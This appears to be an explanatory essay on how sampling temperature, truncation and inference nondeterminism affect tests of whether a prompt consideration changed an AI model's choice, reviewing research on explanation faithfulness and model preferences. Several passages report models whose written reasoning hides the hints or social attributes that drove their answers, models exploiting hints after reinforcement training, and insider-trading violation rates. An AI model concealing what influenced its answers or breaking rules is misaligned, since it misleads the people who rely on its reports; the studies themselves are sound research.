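The two probabilities the firm would report for the close case, 0.378 and 0.818, hold only at a temperature of 1. For a one-token choice, changing the temperature doesn't change the model's logits, but the software divides them by a different number before sampling. This changes both probabilities and can change the answer to whether "B often delivers late" moved the model.

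### The two cases from low to high temperature

The table gives p(A) without and with the sentence. It also gives the probability of necessity (PN), which is the chance that a choice of A made with the sentence would have been B without it, given the same sampling noise.

| T | Close case: p(A) without → with | Close case: PN | Settled case: p(A) without → with | Settled case: PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
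| Approaching 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 → 0.953 | 0.72 | 0.881 → 0.998 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.378 → 0.818 | 0.54 | 0.731 → 0.953 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.417 → 0.731 | 0.43 | 0.661 → 0.881 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.438 → 0.679 | 0.36 | 0.622 → 0.818 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.469 → 0.593 | 0.21 | 0.562 → 0.679 | 0.17 |

At temperatures near zero, the model chooses whichever option is ahead. In the close case, the sentence turns a small lead for B into a lead for A, so every choice of A depends on it. In the settled case, A is ahead even without the sentence, so deleting it doesn't change the choice, although the sentence shifts the lead toward A by just as much as in the close case.

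This can also happen to two considerations in the same prompt. In the version of the close case where A's lower price contributes 1 of its lead of 1.5, deleting the remark about price leaves A ahead by 0.5. Price adds half as much to the lead as lateness does, but its probability of necessity falls from 0.24 at T = 1 to 0 as T approaches zero, while the probability of necessity for lateness rises to 1.

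At high temperatures the noise outweighs the logits, both probabilities approach one half, and the sentence rarely makes the difference in either case. The settled case peaks at an intermediate temperature because B has almost no chance for the sentence to take away at low temperatures, and the sentence takes away little of B's chance at high ones. If x is exp(−1/T), the odds of B against A without the sentence, then the probability of necessity in the settled case is x(1 − x). This reaches its maximum of one quarter when x is one half, at a temperature of about 1.44.

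How much temperature matters depends on the threshold. If any increase in the probability of A is enough, the sentence moved the model in both cases at every temperature above zero. If the probability of necessity must exceed one half, the settled case never passes, and the close case passes at T = 1 but fails at T = 1.2, where that probability is 0.49.

The verdict also depends on the coupling, meaning whether the rerun reuses the original sampling noise. With fresh noise, the probability of necessity is the chance of B without the sentence, so it approaches one half as the temperature rises. At T = 4 it is 0.53 in the close case and 0.44 in the settled case, far above the figures for shared noise. Most of this probability comes from the randomness of the rerun, since the sentence raises p(A) by only about 0.12 in each case.

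### Treating the logit shift as the reason's real weight

The log-odds of A against B (the natural logarithm of the odds) equal A's lead divided by T. The sentence therefore shifts the log-odds by 2/T in both cases, which is 4 at T = 0.5 and 0.5 at T = 4. Multiplying the shift by T always gives 2. One could read this 2 as the real weight of B's lateness in the model's choice, and the changing figures in the table as side effects of a software setting.

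The proposal has strong advantages. It gives the sentence the same weight in both cases, and it gives price half that weight even at low temperatures, when price never decides the choice. The firm can estimate the figure from repeated runs at any temperature where both options come up often enough to count.

But the unit is arbitrary. Suppose a developer doubled every logit in a model. At T = 2, the altered model would give exactly the same probabilities as the original at T = 1, but the weight of lateness would be 4 instead of 2. So a weight of 2 is meaningful only relative to the weights of other considerations in the same model. Doubling the logits doesn't change the ratio of the lateness weight to the price weight, and for many purposes that ratio may be all the firm needs.

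If there is a third supplier, C, and the sentence lowers only B's logit, multiplying the change in the log-odds of A against B by T still gives the same value at every temperature. This is not true for the log-odds of A against B and C combined.

### Answers that take more than one draw

The proposal fails altogether for long answers. Take the earlier model that writes a line about either delivery or price and then picks a supplier. At T = 1 it matches the close case exactly. Treat the line and the supplier as one draw each, and apply the temperature to both:

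| T | p(A) without the sentence | p(A) with it | Shift in log-odds × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.972 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.818 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.487 | 0.639 | 1.2 |

There is no longer a constant to recover, because the software rescales the probabilities separately for each draw, and the first draw determines which probabilities it rescales next. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. After raising the token probabilities to the power 1/T, the software divides them by their sum so that they add up to 1, and that sum depends on the tokens already drawn.

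A low temperature can even make the most likely answer less likely. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives an example similar to this one. A model uses one opening 44% of the time and always continues it identically. It uses a second opening the other 56% of the time, followed by one of two continuations, so each of those answers has a 28% chance. The answer with the first opening is therefore the most likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling them would raise its chance to 55%. Sampling at T = 0.5 lowers it to 38%, because the software favors the more common opening without accounting for how the continuations divide its probability. At a temperature near zero, the model would almost never give its most likely answer.

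*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports a similar gap. In its two-token example, answers that begin with a token whose continuations are uncertain have a probability of 0.308 at a temperature of 0.5, compared with 0.213 when whole answers are sharpened.

A change of temperature can lead a model to reason differently, as well as changing how consistently the same reasoning leads to the same answer. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which used a language model to simulate the market share of Pampers nappies, warns that changing the temperature may bias the average answer as well as change the spread, because it affects tokens from the first position onward.

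### Cutting off the unlikely options

Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to p. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 excludes the third.

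This can change the verdict abruptly. At T = 1:

- With a top-p of 0.95, the settled case changes. A's probability with the sentence is 0.953, so the sampler drops B and A becomes certain. Without the sentence, B keeps its 27% chance. The close case stays as it was.
- With a top-p of 0.7, A is certain in the settled case with or without the sentence, so the sentence makes no difference.
- With a top-p of 0.6, B is certain in the close case without the sentence and A is certain with it, so every choice of A depends on it.

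A low top-p can thus make the probabilities as extreme as a temperature near zero would, even when the temperature is 1. It also makes it impossible to recover the weight of 2 from the model's answers, because once B's probability is zero, the log-odds are infinite and multiplying by T doesn't help. Truncation can also usefully exclude D, the unusable supplier that the prompt never mentioned. Either a top-k of 2 or a top-p of 0.95 would do this, so the firm would never have to explain why the model chose D.

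### How much temperature changes real answers

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) varied the temperature in a well-known scenario that tests whether a model will commit insider trading. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature. Mistral Small 3.2 24B broke the rules in 59–76% of runs, slightly less often at higher temperatures. Temperature had a large effect on the other two models. DeepSeek V3.1's violation rate rose from 5.3% at T = 0 to 53.3% at T = 0.6 and then fell. Qwen3 235B's rose from 1.7% to about 30% at T = 0.7 and above.

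A single draw between two options can't produce DeepSeek's rise and fall, because raising the temperature only moves the less likely option's probability up towards one half. The pattern suggests that the temperature was changing the course of a longer response, as in the example with two draws, although a single draw among more than two options could also produce it. These are rates of misconduct, so they don't show how much any one consideration contributed. But testing DeepSeek only at T = 0 would have given a very misleading idea of what it does at 0.6.

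Other studies have found that temperature has little effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, found no significant difference in any of eleven models' scores between a temperature of 0 and the vendors' recommended settings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B compare 15 countries on six traits, in five contexts and at six temperatures from 0 to 1. The rankings were nearly identical throughout, with countries moving on average by about half a place at most. Changing the context had a significant effect in 37% of comparisons, and changing the temperature in at most 10%.

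These results fit the table of the two cases better than they may seem to. Temperature can't change which of two options has the higher logit, so a ranking can stay the same while the underlying rates change a good deal. In the close case, with the sentence in the prompt, A is the more likely option at every temperature, but the probability of necessity falls from 0.72 at T = 0.5 to 0.21 at T = 4.

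Post-training may also make models respond less to temperature. This stage comes after a model has learned to predict text, and teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Post-training typically reduced it by a factor of 2 to 5, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. With so few plausible tokens left, sampling settings have little effect on which one is chosen.

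Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked output diversity through the training of the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Across 15 tasks, the average difference fell from 0.32 before post-training to 0.12 in the model that reasons in writing and 0.11 in the one that answers directly. The effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Because every version was sampled with the same settings, the loss must come from the trained weights. Stopping the reasoning model from writing out its reasoning did not restore the variety, so the loss was not a side effect of written reasoning.

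If post-training multiplied every logit by the same number, it would be equivalent to lowering the temperature. Doubling the logits, for example, would give the close case a probability of necessity of 0.72 at T = 1 and the settled case 0.12. Users could then undo the change by raising the temperature, but Karouzos and colleagues conclude that no change made at the sampling stage alone can repair the loss. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports a similar result. For an OLMo model, a temperature of about 1.9 made the output as varied as the training data, but the text was worse and its distribution still didn't match.

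### Temperature zero in practice

Even at a temperature of zero, which turns sampling off, a model's answers can vary. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He describes giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

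Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The software divides up its sums differently depending on how many other requests the server processes in the same batch, and the user can't see how busy the server is. Many engineers blamed the unpredictable timing of the thousands of calculations that a graphics chip does in parallel. Horace He shows that this is mostly wrong, because a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result each time.

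He's team rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The change made the software slower. In a test on a smaller model, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same fix into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips also change answers, especially in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

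Rounding doesn't change the choice in the one-token cases, because the two options are never nearly tied. It is more likely to change written reasoning, which contains hundreds of tokens, some of which will have nearly tied options. If one of those tokens decides whether the model discusses delivery or price, then whether B's lateness moved the model could depend on how many other customers were using the server. Replaying a run with the same noise would therefore require controlling the batch size as well as the random numbers.

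Like Claude Opus 5, several newer models don't offer temperature zero. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the same settings can cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, though the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. Google has deprecated all three settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores them, and future generations will return an error. For OpenAI's models, a user in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes an error message saying that only the default temperature of 1 is supported. People who run open models on their own computers can still choose any temperature.

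A model that ignores the temperature setting is riskier for a firm than one that rejects it. A firm that sends Gemini 3.6 Flash a temperature of zero gets no error, so it may treat a single rerun as conclusive even though the model is still sampling.

### Whether temperature is part of the agent

Suppose the firm runs the close case at T = 0.5 and at T = 2. B's lateness is necessary for 72% of the model's choices of A at the lower temperature and 36% at the higher one. Whether the same model has different reasons at the two settings depends on what kind of thing temperature is.

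The temperature could be part of the agent, as impulsiveness is part of a person's character. The agent is then the model together with its temperature setting, and the difference is not puzzling because the firm has dealt with two agents. This view suits products whose provider fixes the temperature. It is awkward for products that let users change the temperature, because someone who did so halfway through a conversation would be replacing one agent with another.

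Temperature could instead be part of the measuring instrument. On this view, the logits contain the model's preference and sampling only reads it out. Raising the temperature makes the readings vary more, as a shakier scale would, but doesn't change the preference being measured. A change in temperature then can't change the model's reasons, and the constant of 2 is the proper measure of lateness. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) takes a similar approach. It reads the probability of each moral choice directly from the model's distribution, with the temperature at 1 so that the figures are unscaled, and notes that researchers can only estimate this quantity for people, by repeating the trial.

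Reading the distribution is a sensible way to study what a model favours, but the comparison with a scale describes the firm's situation poorly. The firm places its order based on the draw, so the draw has consequences and is not just a reading. Training can also double every logit, which affects a one-token choice exactly as halving the temperature does, and nobody would call training part of the instrument.

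The remaining possibility, that temperature belongs to the model's circumstances, seems the best of the three. If someone's hand shakes as they press one of two buttons, the shaking changes how often their preference decides which button they press, but not why they have that preference. Likewise, in a one-token choice, the model can give B's lateness the same weight at both temperatures, even though that weight settles the choice more often at the lower one.

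When a model writes out its reasoning before choosing, temperature can change the reason for the choice, because each sampled word becomes part of the input for what follows. If a higher temperature leads the model to write about price when it would otherwise have written about delivery, the new setting has given the same model a different reason for choosing A.

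## What experiments with repeated sampling have found

Researchers have run versions of the firm's test for several years, mostly to find out whether models explain their own choices accurately. They change something in a prompt, compare the answers, and check the result against the reasons the model gives. They call an explanation faithful if it reports the factors that influenced the answer.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 runs, it picked the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

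Making the younger candidate a man cut that candidate's share of the choices from 74% to 30%, a shift of 0.44, which is as large as in the close case. But with a single run of each version, the model would pick different candidates only 60% of the time.

### Counting changed answers

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that these features systematically influenced the models' answers, although the written reasoning never mentioned them. Turpin and colleagues also asked deliberately ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups. They added weak evidence about what each person was doing or saying, and found that models could use it to justify a socially biased answer.

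Atanasova and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general test, which inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the model's answer changes, the word must have mattered, so a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations leave out.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues raise two objections to this test in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024). A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, which would not show which words mattered. The test also counts only shifts that change the top answer, so it includes a word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% but not one that raises it from 1% to 49%.

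In one of their examples, Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, had to say whether a statement that children were napping on a floor implied, contradicted or left open the claim that children were playing childish games. It gave "contradiction" a probability of 61% and "neutral" 38%. Changing "playing" to "gloriously playing" shifted 21 percentage points of probability between answers, but "contradiction" stayed on top, so a count of changed answers would record no effect.

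### Measuring the shift in probability

Siegel and colleagues measured each word's effect by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities. With two options, this is the absolute difference between p(A) with and without the word. They then correlated the size of the shift with whether the explanation mentioned the word. Repeating the whole question doesn't raise this correlation, because the explanation then mentions unimportant words as often as important ones.

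They tested three sizes of Llama 2 on three tasks. They turned sampling off and recorded the probability of each possible answer. These are the results for the largest model when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Task | Answer-changing words left out | Correlation between shift and mention |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
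| Spotting the sentence that defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for common-sense questions were the most faithful of the three by the count of changed answers, but the least faithful by the correlation. They ranked last on the correlation because they repeated much of the question, and so mentioned most words whether or not those words mattered.

A year later, the same group (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, using 20,000 insertions for each task at temperature zero. They found that the probabilities were hardly needed. A correlation that used only whether the top answer changed accounted for 92% of the variation in the original correlation, while the simple count accounted for 9%. So most of the improvement came from checking how often explanations mention words that don't matter.

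This seems to be because random adjectives rarely have much effect. On one task, only 1.4% of them changed the top answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, and most of the rest barely moved the probabilities. But the firm's sentence about B's lateness has a large effect in the settled case without changing the top answer, so the firm does need the probabilities. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) still relies on changed answers. It has models edit a text and counts an edit as faithful if it changes the model's own prediction.

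Siegel and colleagues also found that, within each model family, larger models gave more faithful explanations. They point out that for an accurate model on their tasks, the true explanation was probably also the one a person would find plausible, so there was little to gain from hiding it. The result may not hold for choices that a model's developers would disapprove of.

Turning sampling off can also distort the size of a shift when a model explains before it answers, because the final probabilities then depend on the one explanation it wrote. The model described earlier writes a line about delivery or price before choosing. With sampling off, that line is always about price when the prompt lacks the sentence about lateness, and always about delivery when the prompt includes it. Adding the sentence therefore raises the probability of A at the last token from 0.20 to 0.90. With sampling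 on, it raises the overall probability of A only from 0.378 to 0.818, so the final probabilities with sampling off overstate the effect by more than half.

### Hints, and answers that change by chance

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put six kinds of hints into multiple-choice questions and checked whether models' written reasoning mentioned the hints they used. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When trial-and-error training led a model to exploit hints more, its reasoning still mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

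Young used the same six categories of hint on 12 open models and 498 exam questions, running each version of a question once at temperature zero. For each question, every hint pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened in 10,276 of about 30,000 runs with a written hint. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The figure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

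But an answer can change to the hinted one by chance. Sampling can cause this at ordinary temperatures, rounding differences can cause it even at temperature zero, and so can adding any text to the prompt. These changes make models look less faithful than they are, because a model has nothing to acknowledge if the hint had no effect. To correct for this, a researcher can estimate how many changes would have happened anyway and subtract that number from the total.

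Young's scores include no such correction, but the sixth kind of hint allows a rough one. It added no text and only reordered the options so that the wrong answer came first. Answers changed to that option in 186 of nearly 6,000 runs, or about 3%. Suppose chance produced 186 changes for every other kind of hint too, and that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in none of them:

| Hint | Changes to the hinted answer | Acknowledged | Acknowledged, leaving out 186 chance changes |
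|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 50% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 59% |
| Hidden data lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 80% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 83% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 84% |

Chance could therefore explain a good part of the very low figure for the first hint, which changed few answers, but much less of the other figures. The estimate could be off in either direction, because reordering the options can itself influence a model but may disturb the reasoning less than an added sentence does. It would be better to run the prompt without the hint many times and count how often each answer comes up, as Huang and Zhang did in their study of sycophancy.

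A test that counts only changed answers also misses hints that make the model more likely to choose an answer it already favoured, as the sentence about lateness does in the settled case.

The scores also depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the hint about a professor, the judge gave a figure of 53.9%, while a procedure that first searched the reasoning for tell-tale phrases gave 97.3%. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint, but the phrase search accepted any mention of it. A model can mention the professor and then disregard the professor's view, so the judge's question is closer to what the firm wants to know. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, whereas Chen and colleagues found 39%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

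*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A firm that sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer even when it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. The "nudged reasoning" that Macar and colleagues found by resampling fits this argument, because the hint affected the answer at least partly through the steps the model wrote down.

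### Comparing each consideration's effect with the stated reasons

Matton and colleagues studied the considerations already in a question instead of adding a hint, which is artificial and usually shouldn't affect the answer. They had GPT-4o list these considerations, then rewrite the question with one of them removed or changed. They collected 50 answers to each version from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 30 questions about social groups and 30 from medical licensing exams.

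They measured each consideration's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the edited and original questions:

effect = Σ_y P_edited(y) × ln[P_edited(y) / P_original(y)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and the effect is zero if the edit changes nothing. With several edits, the effect is the average across them. Deleting the sentence about lateness gives an effect of 0.47 in the close case and 0.27 in the settled case. The measure has no direction, so a consideration that favours A can score the same as one that counts against it.

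Because the divergence can't be negative, sampling noise makes even an irrelevant remark seem to have some effect. With two options and 50 runs of each version, the average measured divergence for such a remark would be about 0.02. Matton and colleagues reduced the noise by fitting one statistical model to all the questions, assuming that similar considerations, such as those about gender, have effects of similar size.

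They then compared the effects with how often the explanations treated each consideration as influential. On the questions about social groups, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On the medical questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the models with confidence. On the social questions, for example, the 90% interval is 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

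In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model is asked which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the actions were ambiguous. But when the question left out the men's wealth, it often named the man who asked for help. Its explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03, and never mentioned their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64.

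Matton and colleagues think safety training made the model reluctant to judge people whose social group it knew. That would be a good reason not to answer, but the model gave a different one. They also told the models to avoid stereotypes, which did not make the explanations more faithful and sometimes made them less so.

A medical question described a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

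A large effect that the explanations never mention is good evidence that they left something out. A small effect that they do mention is harder to interpret, because a second symptom may still support the same diagnosis and hide the effect of the first. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when considerations are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

*LIBERTy* (2026) raises a different problem with counterfactual texts written by a language model. Methods based on such texts do well when researchers check them against edits made by people, because both usually change as few words as possible. They fail when researchers check them against the text that the underlying process would have produced. If B were punctual, its customer reviews would probably be better too, but deleting one sentence leaves the reviews unchanged. This matters more if the firm wants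 to know how the model would have treated a punctual B than if it only wants to know the sentence's effect.

### Changing how strong a consideration is

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, varied the strength of a consideration instead of removing it. They had nine models play a game in which picking 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points, and told them to aim for as many points as possible. They also told the models that picking 3 would bring a momentary feeling of pain, and varied its stated intensity from 1 to 10. They ran each version 50 times at a temperature of 1. In a control without pain, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs.

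Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked 3 in every run at pain levels 1 and 2, in 30% of runs at level 3, in none at level 4, and in at most 4% at higher levels. Keeling and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which assumes that the log-odds of picking 3 change linearly with the pain level. Each extra level multiplied the odds by 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for Llama 3.1 405B. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this is a logit shift of 2.8 per level, compared with 2 for the sentence about lateness.

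Levels 1 and 2 may have affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a way that 50 runs did not reveal. Suppose mild pain lowered its chance of picking 3 from 99.9% to 97%. That is a larger logit shift than in the close case, but there would still be about a one-in-five chance that all 50 runs ended in 3.

The same difficulty arises at the other extreme with Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2, which avoided the painful option however mild the pain. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may have hidden a graded response by making these models avoid any mention of pain.

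When the prompt instead offered pleasure for picking 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always picked 3, at every level of pleasure. For GPT-4o, each extra level of pleasure multiplied the odds of picking 3 by 0.35.

If a model were reacting only to the word "pain", its response wouldn't grow with the pain level. But the models did less well when the prompt described the pain in words. Command R+, a model from Cohere, moved away from 3 as the pain got worse, then went back to it for "excruciating" pain. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three quarters of runs with "extremely intense" pain but in only 8% of runs with "excruciating" pain. Keeling and colleagues think these models didn't rank the words as intended.

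They also caution that a graded response may not mean that pain motivates the model. The model might represent how strongly pain motivates people and use this to imitate a person's choice. It might also avoid pain because it assumes the user would want it to. The experiment can't rule out either explanation.

### Fitting utilities to noisy choices

Economists and psychologists have long known that people sometimes choose differently when offered the same options twice. Random-utility models, such as Thurstone's, explain this by adding random noise to the value of each option. In these models, a person choosing between two options picks the higher-valued one slightly more often when the values are close, and almost always when they are far apart.

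Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this idea to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked the models which of two outcomes they preferred. They generally ran each prompt 10 times at a temperature of 1. In the version of Thurstone's model that they fitted, outcome x has a utility drawn from a bell curve with mean μ_x and variance σ_x². The probability of choosing x over y is then

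P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76% of the time.

Softmax sampling is also a random-utility model, with Gumbel noise instead of the normal noise in Thurstone's model. With two options, either model can reproduce any single probability, but the weight of a consideration can differ between them. The sentence about lateness adds 2 to A's logit lead in both the close and the settled case. In Thurstone's model with variances of 1, the same probabilities imply that the sentence adds 1.72 in the close case and 1.49 in the settled case. So whether the sentence had the same weight in both cases depends on which noise the researcher assumes.

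Some of the apparent noise may not come from sampling. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always picked whichever came first. When Mazeika and colleagues raised the amount to $10,000, it always picked the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always picked the car. They interpret picking the first option as the model's way of expressing indifference, and average the results from both orders. Averaging turns a consistent choice of the first option into a 50% preference for each. The utility model fits the averaged data much better, which supports their interpretation, but the 50% is a poor measure of how random GPT-4o's choices were.

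They report that the fitted means for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely depended on temperature, because the means at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. The correlations would stay that high even if a higher temperature halved every difference between the means, so they show only that the relative values were stable.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. For the largest, the chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, was below 1%. A model that always preferred the shorter description would never produce a cycle either, so coherence alone doesn't show that a model responds to reasons. Other results make a simple rule like that less likely. The fitted utilities hardly changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages or reworded them. Larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible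 results. They also tended to value steps that lead to good outcomes, and this pattern disappeared when the prompt gave unrealistic odds, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

The method can reveal considerations that a model would deny. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves for how GPT-4o's utility rose with the number of lives saved in each country, then used them to calculate how many lives in one country were worth one in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly. The exchange rate depends on the fitted curves as well as on the model's choices, so it is less direct evidence than the shift in the nursing example.

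*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the method to 144 scenarios about education. It compared all 10,296 possible pairs 10 times each, at a temperature of 1. Ten runs are weak evidence about any one pair, because a model with no preference will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. The fitted model compensates by combining evidence from every comparison that involves the same scenario.

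### Which of the five views each experiment tests

Matton and colleagues compare answers with and without a consideration, which tests the view that a reason moves a choice by making it more likely. Counting changed answers at a temperature of zero tests only whether the consideration changed the model's most probable option. This count doesn't test the view that holds the random draw fixed, because neither run involves a random draw and the count can't show what would have happened to a choice the model made with sampling on.

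The experiments on points and pain, and those on utilities, measure how a model responds across many related prompts, so they can show the patterns that the tendency view requires. They also bear on the view that a reason must be more than an influence, because they can rule out some simple associations. Studies of hints bear on the view that a reason must work through the actual reasoning, but they compare the reasoning with the answer without changing the reasoning. Resampling from the middle of the text tests that view more directly.

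An experiment that only changes the prompt cannot determine whether a consideration made the difference in a particular run. In the nursing example, Tian and Pearl's bounds imply that swapping the genders would have changed between 59% and 95% of the choices in the runs where GPT-3.5 picked the 26-year-old woman. More runs would barely narrow this range. To find out whether a particular choice would have changed, a researcher would need to know how the software drew the tokens and what random numbers it used.
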